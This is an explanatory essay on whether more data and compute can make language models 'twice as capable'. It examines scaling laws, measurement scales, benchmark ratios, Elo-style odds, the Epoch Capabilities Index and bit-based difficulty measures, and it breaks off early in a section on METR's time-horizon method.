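# Would more data and compute double the capability of large language models, and what would "doubling" mean?

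## The claim, the terms it uses, and the argument against it

A large language model is a computer program that reads and writes text. The best-known are those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Companies build these models by running a learning procedure on an enormous amount of text. Since about 2020, they have improved them largely by *scaling*, which means using more text, larger models and more computing power ("compute"). Many people in the industry expect scaling to keep working, and some predict that more data and compute will make the models twice as capable.

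Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, made a version of the claim on a podcast in November 2024. He expected two or three more "turns of the crank" within five years, each worth "a factor of two, factor of three, factor of four of capability", as quoted in eWeek's *Former Google CEO AI Warning*. People were debating whether scaling had peaked, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had just posted that "there is no wall", according to ITPro's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt rejects claims AI scaling has peaked*.

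Most people accept a weaker claim, that a bigger model trained with more compute is better. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), a practitioner's note on training models, treats that idea as the foundation of the whole AI industry, but warns that scaling is less simple in practice than it sounds. Ranking one model above another doesn't establish how much more capable it is, so the claim that it is twice as capable needs a further argument.

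### How developers train a language model

*Pretraining* is the first and broadest stage of training a language model. Developers split a very large body of text into *tokens*, each usually a word or part of a word. The model reads a run of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Developers train it to give a high probability to the token that actually comes next, which is called *next-token prediction*. Text suits this method unusually well. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* points out that a model can rank the five most likely next words, whereas a single pixel of video means almost nothing by itself.

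To see how the scoring works, take the words "The quick brown fox jumped", which the lecture slides *LLM Scaling Laws* use as their example. Suppose that a model, having read "The", gives "quick" a probability of 5%, and then gives "brown" 50%, "fox" 90% and "jumped" 40%. The penalty for each token is the negative natural logarithm of its probability: 3.00, 0.69, 0.11 and 0.92. The average of these, 1.18, is the *loss*, in units of nats per token. Chang, in *Scaling Laws for LLMs*, gives the general formula:

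L = −(1/N) Σ ln p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁)

Here N is the number of tokens, and p is the probability the model gave token wᵢ after reading the ones before it. A lower loss is better. Some writers prefer *perplexity*, which is e raised to the power of the loss. The perplexity for the fox sentence is about 3.2, so the model was on average as unsure as if it were choosing among 3.2 equally likely tokens.

Training changes the model's *parameters*, the adjustable numbers inside it. A large model has hundreds of billions of them. After each batch of text, the training program works out which small change to each parameter would have lowered the loss, makes those changes, and goes on to the next batch. When training ends, the parameters normally stay fixed while people use the model.

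The loss never reaches zero, because language is not fully predictable. Dynomight explains this in *First principles on AI scaling* with a *scaling law*, a formula relating loss to parameters and tokens that researchers fitted to the results of many training runs. In that formula, the minimum loss is 1.69 nats per token, although nobody knows the true minimum. More data or a larger model can reduce only the part of the loss above the minimum, called the *reducible loss*.

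*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that training takes. It follows from the other two quantities, since the program must do some arithmetic for every parameter on every token. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token, so a model with 70 billion parameters that reads 1.4 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. This makes "doubling the inputs" ambiguous, because doubling only the text doubles compute, while doubling both the text and the parameters quadruples it.

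Developers no longer use compute only for pretraining. In *reinforcement learning*, a later stage, the model attempts a task (such as a mathematics problem), a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. *Inference compute* is the arithmetic the finished model uses when it answers. It grows with the length of the answer, including any reasoning the model writes out first, so the model can use more of it on a hard question without further training.

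*Effective compute* counts better algorithms as if they were extra hardware. If a new method reaches with 10²³ FLOP a result for which the older method needed twice that, effective compute has doubled, even if the hardware is the same. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* lists three possible results of such gains: more copies of a model, faster copies, or more intelligent ones. Doubling the number of copies is a well-defined doubling of how much work gets done, since two thousand copies can answer about twice as many routine questions in a day as one thousand. But people who say "twice as capable" usually seem to mean that each copy can do more.

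### Three claims that share the word "doubling"

The claim is that capability doubles when the inputs double. Metavert's *Intelligence Scaling*, an online explainer, says that doubling the effective compute of training roughly doubles measurable intelligence on standard tests. Altman gave a very different account in *Three Observations*, from February 2025, where he wrote that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". Under a logarithmic relationship, each doubling of resources adds the same amount of intelligence, so the two accounts cannot both describe the same quantity.

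*Capability doubles over some period, while the inputs grow many times larger.* Schmidt's statement fits this reading because he gave his factors per turn of the crank, without saying how much compute a turn takes. Each step in OpenAI's series from GPT-1 to GPT-4 multiplied pretraining compute by roughly 100. If a turn means another such step, and the gain spreads evenly over the six or seven doublings in a factor of 100, then his "factor of two" comes to about 11% more capability per doubling of compute, and his "factor of four" to about 23%. Schmidt could therefore be right even if doubling the inputs fell far short of doubling capability.

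Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, made a similar claim at a conference five days after Schmidt's podcast came out. He said that Moore's law, the long-running pattern of growth in the number of transistors on a chip, had meant a doubling in performance every 18 months, and that with AI the doubling now came "every six months or so", according to Microsoft's *Ignite KEY01 Full Transcript* (2024). Over five years that makes ten doublings, or a factor of about 1,000. Schmidt's numbers, over the same five years, give anything from 4 (two turns at a factor of two) to 64 (three turns at a factor of four). It is impossible to tell which man was closer without knowing what each was measuring.

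Accounts of the claim also differ on what doubles. Nadella said "performance", while Computer Weekly's *Microsoft Ignite* put "AI capabilities double every six months" in its headline. Two months later, in *Bangalore AI Tour Keynote*, Nadella (2025) spoke of a doubling of "capacity", which could describe computing hardware at least as well as what the models can do. Windows Central reported that on another occasion he credited the six-month doubling of model performance to pretraining, inference and system design together. The claim would then be about the combined result of several kinds of progress, and would not show what data and compute achieve by themselves.

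"Doubling" can mean that a named measurement doubles. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, tracks the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. That length has doubled repeatedly. Zorpette's *Large Language Models Are Improving Exponentially* reports the trend and an extrapolation from it, in which models by 2030 would finish in hours what takes a person a month of work (167 hours). This kind of claim is the easiest to check because anyone can look at the data. But the headline describes the models as improving exponentially, when the data cover only the length of tasks they can complete.

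*Capability* here means what a system can do over a stated range of tasks, not its score on any one test. People conflate the claims when they observe that a measurement has doubled, describe this as a doubling of capability, and then attribute it to a doubling of the inputs.

### What "twice" requires of a scale

The word "twice" is meaningful on only some numerical scales. In 1946, the psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales by which changes to their numbers preserve what the numbers mean. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) applied his scheme to AI.

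An *ordinal scale* gives only order, so replacing the numbers 1, 2, 3 with 1, 10, 500 loses no information. Perrier's example is a leaderboard, which shows that model A ranks above model B but not by how much. On an *interval scale*, equal differences mean the same thing everywhere but the zero is arbitrary, so one may multiply all the numbers by a positive constant and add another constant. Perrier's hypothetical example is a capability score from item response theory, a statistical method that estimates an underlying ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers. A *ratio scale* has both equal differences and a true zero, so the only change allowed is multiplying by a positive constant, which changes the unit. Length, training time, energy use and the number of parameters in a model are all measured on ratio scales.

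Temperature shows the difference between the last two. Celsius is an interval scale, so going from 1°C to 2°C is the same amount of warming as going from 2°C to 3°C. But 2°C is not twice as hot as 1°C. The numbers have that ratio only because the Celsius scale puts its zero at the freezing point of water. In Fahrenheit, the same two temperatures are 35.6 and 33.8 degrees. The Kelvin scale starts at absolute zero, the lower limit of temperature, so 2 kelvin is twice 1 kelvin. For example, a thin gas in a sealed container pushes on the walls twice as hard at 600 kelvin as at 300.

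Suppose the resources in Altman's formula are training compute alone, and intelligence equals the base-10 logarithm of that compute. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP then scores 24, and one trained with twice as much scores 24.3. If we count compute in units of 10¹⁵ FLOP, as engineers often do, the same two models score 9 and 9.3. The difference is still 0.3, but the ratio between the scores has changed, from a gain of about 1% to a gain of about 3%. Taken literally, then, the formula defines an interval scale, on which every doubling of compute adds the same amount and "twice as intelligent" has no fixed meaning.

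### The sceptical argument

The case against the doubling claim brings together several objections that people often make separately. In its fullest form it has six premises.

1. "Twice" needs a ratio scale. Anyone who calls one model twice as capable as another owes an account of what zero capability would be, and of why the distances above zero are equal. Even a plain ordering may be too much to ask. Perrier notes that a system can excel at some tasks and lag at others, in which case there may be no single line on which to place every model.

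2. It must be a scale of the thing people care about, and not only of a proxy. Test scores pass the formal requirement easily, since twenty correct answers are twice ten. But few people want correct answers on a test for their own sake. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* gives the example of FrontierMath, a collection of hard mathematics problems: it would be silly to conclude from a score of one half that mathematics is halfway to automation. On this view most test scores have no natural units, because the designer's choice of questions stretches some parts of the scale and squeezes others.

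3. Open-ended tasks have no such scale. An *open-ended task* is one with no answer key and no fixed best result, such as writing a report, designing a product or doing research. What would a report twice as good as another look like? One can count its pages, the hours it saved or the price it fetched, and each of these has a true zero, but each is a ratio scale of something other than the quality of the report. (A defender can reply that hours and money are often what the buyer cares about. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* itself counts profits, and the speed-up that people get from AI help, among the measures with natural units.)

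4. Where a scale does exist, doubling the inputs yields much less than a doubling. The usual evidence is the scaling laws, in which prediction error falls by only a modest fraction each time data or compute doubles. Altman's logarithm points the same way, and he was arguing for scaling when he wrote it.

5. Quality limits the supply of useful data, as well as quantity. More text helps only if it has something left to teach. The newsletter AI Snake Oil pointed out that data, model size and compute had historically grown together, and asked what would happen if good data ran short while the other two could still grow. Programs that play Go escaped the problem by playing against themselves, which gave them as many fresh games as they wanted. The newsletter thought that this might carry over to writing code, but expected such domains to be the exception, and saw no prospect of indefinite self-improvement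 on more open-ended work such as translation.

6. The training objective or the architecture may set a ceiling. Scaling laws describe how well a model predicts the next word, and users want other things from it. The essay *AI scaling myths*, from the same newsletter, argues that no comparable law governs the appearance of new abilities, so that past gains give no assurance of future ones. Some abilities have indeed arrived abruptly: Our World in Data cites three-digit addition, which early models struggled with and larger ones handled easily past a certain size. As for architecture, a common complaint is that a model stops learning for good once training ends, whereas people never stop.

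People who believe in scaling can accept the facts behind the sceptics' worries about data and the training objective. *Will scaling work?* presents the dispute as a debate in which the believer grants that much of the training text is irrelevant junk and that next-token prediction has almost nothing to do with the tasks people want done. The believer sees this as a reason for optimism because models have come so far despite both problems.

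Premises 1 to 3 (that "doubling" needs a ratio scale, that the scale must measure the right thing, and that open-ended work has no such scale) concern meaning, so training a larger model will not settle them. Premise 3 is the least secure of these, because someone might yet construct the missing scale. People had thermometers long before they had absolute zero. A sceptic in 1750 would have been right that the thermometers of the day gave "twice as hot" no meaning, but wrong to conclude that the phrase could have none. Premises 4 to 6 (the small return on a doubling, the limited supply of good data, and the possible ceiling) concern fact, and experiments bear on them directly.

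Either group can fail even if the other holds. Suppose data proves plentiful, no ceiling appears, and in three years models write better reports than any human expert. The doubling claim would still have no definite meaning for reports, though few people would care. Or suppose somebody finds an excellent ratio scale for the quality of research. "Twice as capable" would then have a clear meaning for research, but it might be clearly false that doubling the compute achieves it.

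A sceptic also has to be careful about using all six premises at once. If the quality of a report has no scale, nobody can show whether it doubles or grows by less than that when compute doubles. The premise about small returns therefore applies only to what can be measured. It also counts only against the claim that doubling the inputs doubles capability. It doesn't rule out Schmidt's kind of claim, in which the inputs grow a hundredfold, or METR's, in which task length doubles.

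## Whether test scores, winning odds and capability indices can show a doubling

A sceptic wants to see a ratio scale that measures the right thing. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, reviewed the main measures of AI progress and concluded that none of them provides a good y-axis. Lewis defines this as the vertical axis of a graph that measures capability on an interval scale or, ideally, a ratio scale. The post appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum on 4 August 2026, six months after *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* raised the same worry more briefly.

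### From a score to what people care about

Suppose one person gets six out of ten questions right on a maths test and another gets four. Lewis finds it absurd to conclude that the first person is 50% better at maths. He says the conclusion takes two steps. One goes from the measurement (ten marked questions) to what the questions measure, which is skill at questions of that kind. The other goes from that skill to what people care about, which is being good at maths.

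The order of the two people survives both steps fairly well. If higher scores tend to go with more skill, and more skill at test questions tends to go with being better at maths, then the person with six is probably the better mathematician. How probable depends on how reliable the test is and how closely its questions resemble the maths that matters. (Strictly, two weak correlations in a row don't guarantee a third, so even the order is a bet.)

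Showing how many times better one person is than another at maths takes far stronger assumptions than showing who is better. Scores of six and four have a ratio of 1.5. If skill grows with the square of the score, the ratio of skills is 2.25, and if it grows with the square root, the ratio is 1.22. The person who scored six comes first in each case, so evidence about who is better can't show which case is right. That person is 1.5 times as good at maths only if skill is proportional to the score and being good at maths is proportional to skill.

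Sometimes both steps are short, as in sprinting. Someone who runs 100 metres in 20 seconds is about half as fast as a professional sprinter, because the time over 100 metres is very nearly what people mean by speed. Lewis contrasts this with football. Running speed has a true zero, and faster players are generally better, but footballing ability doesn't rise in proportion to speed. The size of the gap between a great player and an ordinary professional also depends on what is measured. Zinedine Zidane didn't run ten times faster than other professionals or kick the ball ten times harder, but the best players are ahead by orders of magnitude in championships or earnings.

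AI tests have this problem across their whole range of scores. A score of zero seldom means no ability, and a score of 100% seldom means mastery. Between them, the value of each extra point varies widely with the task. An autopilot that gives the correct control input 99% of the time is useless, so nearly all the value comes in the last fraction of a percent. For scientific breakthroughs, a 1% success rate might already be transformative.

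The people who replied under Lewis's post mostly accepted this much. One said that "basically everyone who works on the metrics" agreed with him. Another thought AI capability was too broad to ask about. Lionel Messi may be better than anyone at scoring with his left foot, this commenter wrote, but some players on the commenter's amateur team would defend a corner better. The commenter suggested asking narrower questions, such as how likely a model is to finish a problem that takes a skilled person a week.

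### One pair of results and its several ratios

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of coloured-grid puzzles. The solver sees a few examples of a grid before and after a change, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. In February 2026 ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, verified a score of 84.6% for Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. In July it verified 92.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. How much better is the later result?

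| What one counts | February | July | July divided by February |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles solved | 84.6% | 92.5% | 1.09 |
| Puzzles failed | 15.4% | 7.5% | 0.49 |
| Odds of success (solved ÷ failed) | 5.5 | 12.3 | 2.25 |
| Chance of solving ten in a row | 19% | 46% | 2.4 |

The last row assumes that success on one puzzle does not affect the chance of success on the next. Every measure in the table has a true zero, so every ratio in it is legitimate. It is correct to say that the odds more than doubled, and also that the score rose by 9%. Which measure matters depends on the use, so none of them alone defines "doubling". A firm that pays for each mistake cares about the number of failures, which halved. A firm that needs ten correct steps in sequence cares about the chance of getting all ten right, which more than doubled.

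A score of 84.6% cannot double, because it can rise by a factor of 1.18 at most before reaching 100%. A move from 1% to 2% doubles the score and roughly doubles the odds of success, but hardly changes the failure rate. Near 100%, the failure rate can keep halving indefinitely, and each halving roughly doubles the odds. Whether progress appears to be flattening out therefore also depends on which measure is used.

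The choice of puzzles matters too. According to *Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026), people designed most of the items in the ARC series by hand and calibrated their difficulty against human performance. If the designers had doubled the number of puzzles by adding ones that neither model could solve, the same two models would have scored 42.3% and 46.3%. The ratio of their scores would still be 1.09, but the odds would have risen by a factor of only 1.17 instead of 2.25.

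None of these ratios measures the effect of doubling the inputs. Different companies built the two models, and we can't tell from a score how much data or compute went into either.

### Jumps that depend on the metric

The way answers are scored can also make progress look sudden. Around 2022, researchers began to call abrupt gains, like the one in three-digit addition, "emergent abilities". In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps came from the scoring method. Arithmetic answers usually got credit only if they were entirely correct. When they instead scored models of GPT-3's generation by how far each answer was from the correct one, performance improved gradually with model size.

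If an answer is ten tokens long and the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of a perfect answer is p¹⁰. As p rises from 0.7 to 0.8 to 0.9, the share of perfect answers rises from 3% to 11% to 35%, so steady improvement on each token can look like a sudden leap to someone who counts only perfect answers. A 7% relative increase in p roughly doubles the share of perfect answers, because 1.07¹⁰ is about 2.

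This explains the leap but doesn't make it any less real. Someone who wants a correct sum can't use one with only nine of its ten digits right, so the all-or-nothing score may be closer to what that person cares about. A smooth curve is easier to extrapolate, but that doesn't mean it measures the right thing.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) cites two later studies of how well training compute predicts test performance. Owen (2024) found that it predicts performance moderately well, and Schaeffer and others (2025) showed that the quality of the prediction depends on the metric. Lewis applies the same arithmetic to long tasks, in which many actions in a row must go right. A small gain in the reliability of each action then produces a large gain in the share of tasks completed.

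### Winning odds

Games come closest to giving "twice as good" a meaning. The Bradley-Terry model assigns each player a strength s, and sets the probability that A beats B at

P(A beats B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

The odds that A beats B are then s_A divided by s_B. This makes strength a ratio scale, because a player of strength zero loses to everyone and doubling a player's strength doubles their odds of beating any given opponent. Lewis thinks people underappreciate this, and says he did too until Toby Ord pointed it out to him.

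Chess Elo ratings use the same model in another form. A player's rating is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of their strength, plus a constant that sets where the ratings start. Doubling the odds therefore adds 400 × log₁₀ 2, or about 120 points, whatever the player's starting rating. A lead of 100 points gives a 64% chance of winning or, where draws are possible, a 64% total for the chance of a win plus half the chance of a draw. Equal gaps in rating represent equal odds, but the zero point is arbitrary, so a player rated 2,800 isn't twice as good as one rated 1,400. That gap of 1,400 points means odds of about 3,000 to one.

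The method also works outside board games. On LMArena, a public site, people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one, and the operators turn the votes into ratings. One can also treat a test as an opponent, so that each right answer is a win for the model and each wrong one a loss. A model that scores 50% then has winning odds of 1:1, and one that scores 33% has odds of 1:2, so the better model has twice the strength. By this measure, the July result on ARC-AGI-2 is about 140 Elo points above the February one.

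So "twice the odds of winning" has an exact meaning, and a model can double its odds. But the odds measure only winning. That is nearly enough for a game like chess, where being good is almost the same as winning, but not for coding. If one model beats another at competitive programming 99.9% of the time, its odds are about 1,000 to one, but it doesn't follow that it is 1,000 times better at writing software.

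Lewis gives an example of why. Suppose an employer is choosing between Alice and Bob, and Alice is 10% more productive. An employer who can detect productivity differences of 1% will nearly always pick Alice, so her odds of winning will be very high. One who can detect only differences of 50% will pick her little more than half the time, even though the productivity gap is the same. Winning odds depend on both the size of a gap and how finely the contest detects it, so the odds alone don't show how large the gap is.

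Even in chess, winning odds are an imperfect measure of strength. The best engines now never lose to a human, which makes their odds infinite, but people hesitate to call them infinitely better. Engines also draw with one another so often that organisers start games from unbalanced positions to learn which engine is stronger. And because the model represents strength as a single quantity, it can't reproduce results in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, as in rock-paper-scissors.

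### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A test soon stops being useful, because the newest models score close to 100% on it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, therefore joins many tests into one capability index. Ho and colleagues, who developed the method with colleagues at Google DeepMind, describe it as similar in spirit to item response theory. The formula is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

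Here C_m is the capability of model m, and D_b is the difficulty of test b. The slope α_b is larger when a small gain in capability raises the score on test b more. The function σ is the S-shaped logistic curve, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. With a slope of 1, a model whose capability is one unit below the test's difficulty scores 27%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%, a model one unit above it scores 73%, and a model two units above it scores 88%.

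The researchers couldn't observe C, D or α directly, so they used a program to search for the values that best reproduced 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. Different models took different sets of tests, but the sets overlapped, so the models could still be compared, much as two chess players who have never met can be compared through shared opponents.

Many sets of capabilities, difficulties and slopes fit the scores equally well. Adding the same constant to every capability and difficulty leaves the differences between them unchanged, so the predicted scores don't change. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope doesn't change the predicted scores either. Ho and colleagues therefore had to choose a zero and a unit, which they did by giving WinoGrande, an easy older test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4 is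 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. The published index uses a different convention, which puts GPT-5 at 150.

The index can't show a doubling of capability because its zero point is arbitrary. GPT-5 scores 2.65 and GPT-4 scores 1.60, a ratio of 1.66. Moving the zero up by 0.55 would make the ratio exactly 2, and the index would fit all 1,324 scores equally well.

The index cannot be converted into a single change in odds, because the tests have different slopes. Rearranging the formula shows that a gain of Δ in capability multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^(αΔ), where α is the test's slope. The gap of 1.05 units between GPT-4 and GPT-5 therefore multiplies the odds by 2.9 on a test with a slope of 1, and by 8.2 on a test with a slope of 2. If every test had the same slope, a special case psychometricians call the Rasch model, the factor would be the same for all of them and the index would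 have the same advantages as Elo. Lewis points out that even then, the scale would still measure only how well models answer test questions.

The paper does allow an estimate of how much capability a doubling of compute adds. Ho and colleagues took three families of Meta's Llama models, each built with the same methods and data but at different sizes, and fitted a line, C = k ln F + b, where C is capability and F is training compute. The average value of k was 0.168, so doubling the compute adds 0.168 × ln 2, or about 0.12 units. On a test with a slope of 1, this improves the odds of a correct answer by about 12%, and doubling those odds would take about 60 times the compute. The value of k ranges from 0.12 to 0.20 across the three families, so doubling the odds could take between 32 and about 320 times the compute. Since the models in each family shared the same data, these figures mostly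 reflect the effect of larger models and provide little evidence about the effect of more text.

One commenter objected that steady progress on the index is exactly the same as exponential improvement in other units. The objection is largely right. Epoch's leading models gained about 0.55 units a year, which on a test with a slope of 1 multiplies the odds by 1.7 every year, so a straight line for C and an exponential for the odds describe the same results. Lewis makes a similar point about the index and METR's task lengths, which he regards as the same graph with different vertical axes. But he takes this as a reason to distrust both axes, since the data don't determine whether capability is more like C or like e^C.

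### How the choice of tests can bend the trend

An index with an arbitrary zero could still have meaningful intervals, as Celsius does. Then "progress was twice as fast this year" would make sense even though "twice as capable" wouldn't. Here, whether one unit equals another depends on the logistic curve the researchers chose.

The choice of curve matters most for scores near 0% and 100%. On the logistic curve, going from 95% to 99% on a test takes about ten times as large a gain in capability as going from 50% to 54%. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, on which the two gains are equal. The line fitted the scores as well as the curve did, explaining 86.8% of the variation compared with 86.4%. Lewis gives this little weight because the overall results barely change. The models' ranks alone, without the intervals between them, still correlate at about 0.97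 with the index.

He worries more about the assumption that every test follows the same curve, apart from shifting and stretching. There is no obvious reason why chess puzzles, science questions and coding problems should all relate to general capability in the same way. Without this assumption, the data determine only the order of the models, but even with it, the trend depends on which tests people happen to write. For example, if AI progress were slowing down but each new test separated models more sharply over a narrower range, the two effects could cancel out and produce a straight line.

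This is plausible, because people design new tests to separate the models of the day. Ho and colleagues found that progress sped up in about April 2024, from 0.35 units a year to 0.69. Reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, arrived later that year, as did many new tests of maths, coding and multi-step reasoning, at which such models are especially good. Lewis suspects that the newer tests gave the newer models' strengths more weight in the index. He found that tests from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average as earlier ones, or about twice as steep without a statistical correction that pulls the slopes towards zero. Growth in METR's task lengths sped up at around the same time, and he suspects a similar cause.

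He also calls this evidence far from conclusive. The same pattern would appear if progress in the models really had sped up, the tests happened to become steeper at the same time, and the formula correctly separated the two effects. Refitting the index using only each model's results on tests older than the model would help settle the question, but it would leave much less data.

Ho and colleagues checked their index in several ways. They refitted it a hundred times with tests dropped at random and got a median rate of 0.54 units a year, against 0.55 with all the tests. Using a different test to set the zero and the unit changed little. For tests with more than 40 scores, the single capability number accounts for about 81% of the variation in results. They also checked whether developers had tuned their models to the tests they advertise. Models scored 0.12 units higher on those tests than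 on the others, but random splits of the tests often produced gaps of that size.

These checks show that the trend doesn't come from just a handful of tests. They don't answer Lewis's objection, because a random half of the tests drifts towards reasoning just as the full set does. The researchers' procedure for detecting acceleration raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average when they ran it on invented data with no acceleration, and they recommend it only for flagging things for further study.

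They don't believe that capability is really a single number. Anthropic's Claude models do better on a coding test than the index predicts and worse on a test that uses images, while Google's Gemini models tend to do the opposite. They also say that splitting one test arbitrarily into two makes it count double in the fit, and that it is unclear what a capability score of 3 would mean.

According to Lewis, Epoch goes further in its FAQ than the paper does, claiming that the index is linear in capability, or at least in how impressive models are. One result in the paper is awkward for that view. The method put the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 at possibly twice the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but many people had found the later jump less impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the later jump seem less impressive, or that there was too little data on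 the older models. Lewis thinks there was never a reason to expect the intervals to match impressiveness. Sparse data may well be the better explanation in this case, but if so, the intervals were wrong.

### Attempts to build a ratio scale

Some researchers have tried to construct the missing scale. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) grade questions by what they demand rather than by how many models fail them. They wrote 18 rubrics, for demands such as reasoning, attention and various kinds of knowledge, and had a language model rate thousands of test questions on each. The levels run from 0, for no demand of that kind, to 5 and above. A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level at which its success rate falls to one half.

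A commenter under *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* recommended this framework, comparing it to an IQ test rather than a school exam, with more predictive power. The comparison is a little unfortunate, because the demand scales have a natural zero and IQ scores don't. Even so, saying that a model at level 4 has twice the ability of one at level 2 assumes that the rubric's levels are equally spaced and that the rating model applied them evenly. The framework does make it easier to connect test results to what people care about, because it describes what a task requires and so can be applied to tasks outside the test. But it yields a profile of abilities, with no rule for combining them into a measure of general capability.

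Hernández-Orallo takes a different route with a test that he published in October 2026. Each item is a sequence, such as H, H, L, B, B, C, N, O, F, N, N, and the model must supply the next five terms. (These are the first letters of the symbols of the chemical elements.) He defines the difficulty of an item without reference to who can solve it. Take a fixed "reference" language model, show it the sequence, and look for the cheapest hint that lets it continue correctly. Then

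difficulty = cost of the hint + log₂(tokens the reference model uses)

both in bits. The cost of a hint is the base-2 logarithm of how improbable the reference model finds it after reading the sequence. A hint with a probability of about one in a thousand costs 10 bits. If the reference model then needs a thousand tokens of working, that adds 10 more, and the difficulty is 20.

The formula adapts Leonid Levin's measure of complexity. Suppose a solver tries every possible explanation of the sequence, starting with the more likely and quicker ones. It will find the right one in a time of at most about 2 to the power of the difficulty, so each extra bit of difficulty doubles the maximum search time. Because difficulty is calculated from the item itself, researchers can write questions that no existing model can solve and still rate their difficulty. Hernández-Orallo also excludes any item for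 which a rival explanation of similar complexity predicts a different continuation.

The pipeline generated 151 items, of which 51 passed every check with Qwen3-14B, a small open model, as the reference. He gave these 51 to twelve models. Success fell as difficulty rose, with a rank correlation of −0.79. A model's ability is the difficulty at which it solves half the items. His fitted curves put the ability of GPT-5.6 Sol at about 160 bits and that of Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model, at about 87. The scale has a zero and a unit, and on it GPT-5.6 Sol is about 1.8 times as able as Claude Haiku 4.5.

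The 1.8 changes only to 1.9 when Microsoft's Phi-4 is the reference. Results for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite depend more on the reference. GPT-5.6 Sol is 2.1 times as able as Flash-Lite by one reference and 1.5 times by the other, and the two references rank Flash-Lite and Haiku in opposite orders. The search for the smallest hint is also incomplete, so the difficulties are upper estimates, and few items are at the hard end.

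What counts as a doubling here also depends on the unit. Going from 80 bits to 160 doubles ability in bits, but the items then require 2⁸⁰ (about 10²⁴) times as much search time. Hernández-Orallo counts in bits, and his theory gives a reason for doing so, but someone who cares about search time could use the same data and call a gain of one bit a doubling, because each extra bit doubles the search time.

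He argues that the test is relevant to what people care about because inferring the mechanism behind some data is a very general kind of problem, found throughout education and science. He acknowledges that the test covers only sequences, in English and mostly from Western culture. Ability on the test correlates at 0.76 with Epoch's index across the ten models that appear in both. Such a correlation supports the test's ranking of the models, but it can't establish that a model with twice the bits is twice as good at research or at running a business.

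Another response is to publish a probability instead of a capability score. Caruso, the founder of Q16, described one such plan in a reply to Lewis. His company asks a panel concrete questions about what changed each quarter and uses the answers to derive a probability that expresses how near AI is to a defined threshold. A probability has a true zero, so it can double, but the doubling would be in the panel's confidence rather than in AI capability. Caruso grants that defining the threshold raises Lewis's problem again, and says that this part is unsolved.

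### Two ways out

Lewis ends with two possibilities and doesn't fully commit to either. In the more modest one, people stop talking about a general quantity of capability and instead ask specific questions, each answered in its own units. For example, they would use incidents, insurance premiums and newly discovered software flaws to judge whether AI is a major cybersecurity risk. He thinks economic measures are the least bad of the general ones, since people at least know what money is for.

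He resists the stronger conclusion that the measures reflect nothing real. If that were true, any definition of capability would be as good as any other, and some are plainly bad. Defining musicianship as the speed at which a person can play notes would be wrong, even though nobody can say exactly what musicianship is. People can also go slightly beyond ranking things and compare the sizes of some differences. Most would agree that the United States and North Korea are further apart in how democratic they are than Iceland and the United States. Similarly, one can often say that one advance in AI was larger than another without being able to say that it was twice as large.

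The more ambitious possibility is that the measurement of capability is now where the measurement of temperature was before thermodynamics. Early thermometers had limits at both ends, because mercury freezes and alcohol boils, and scales based on the two liquids disagreed slightly in between. Scientists reached an absolute scale by improving their instruments and theory in turn. AI researchers have some advantages in attempting the same, since models don't get tired and researchers can reset them or remove parts of them. Scaling laws are also unusually regular for anything to do with minds, and Lewis wonders whether effective compute might serve the same role as the Carnot engine, the idealised heat engine from which physicists derived the absolute temperature scale.

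But the early thermometers roughly agreed, since most liquids expand almost in proportion to the heat. Measures of AI differ more, with progress linear on some and exponential on others. AI also has no equivalent of the freezing point of water, which let people in different cities check their instruments against the same temperature.

One commenter thought that even temperature was a less tidy example than it looks. For someone who works on quantum computers, close to absolute zero, one degree is far more difficult than it is at room temperature. One could argue that going from 10 to 100 kelvin is the same size of step as from 100 to 1,000. Physicists settled on the kelvin, and its ratios are real, but how much a given ratio matters still depends on what someone is trying to do.

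## Task length as a measure that can double

METR measures AI progress by a model's *time horizon*, which is the length, in human working time, of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Time has a true zero, whereas the zero of the Epoch index is arbitrary. People also already care how long a job takes, and most can picture an hour's work more easily than a change in odds.

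### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues at METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The method starts with a set of tasks, each with written instructions and a program that marks the result as a success or a failure. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) and counted 228 tasks in the current set. Most are software jobs, such as writing a function or training a classifier. Of the 228 tasks, 66 take a person less than a minute, and the longest take up to 30 hours.

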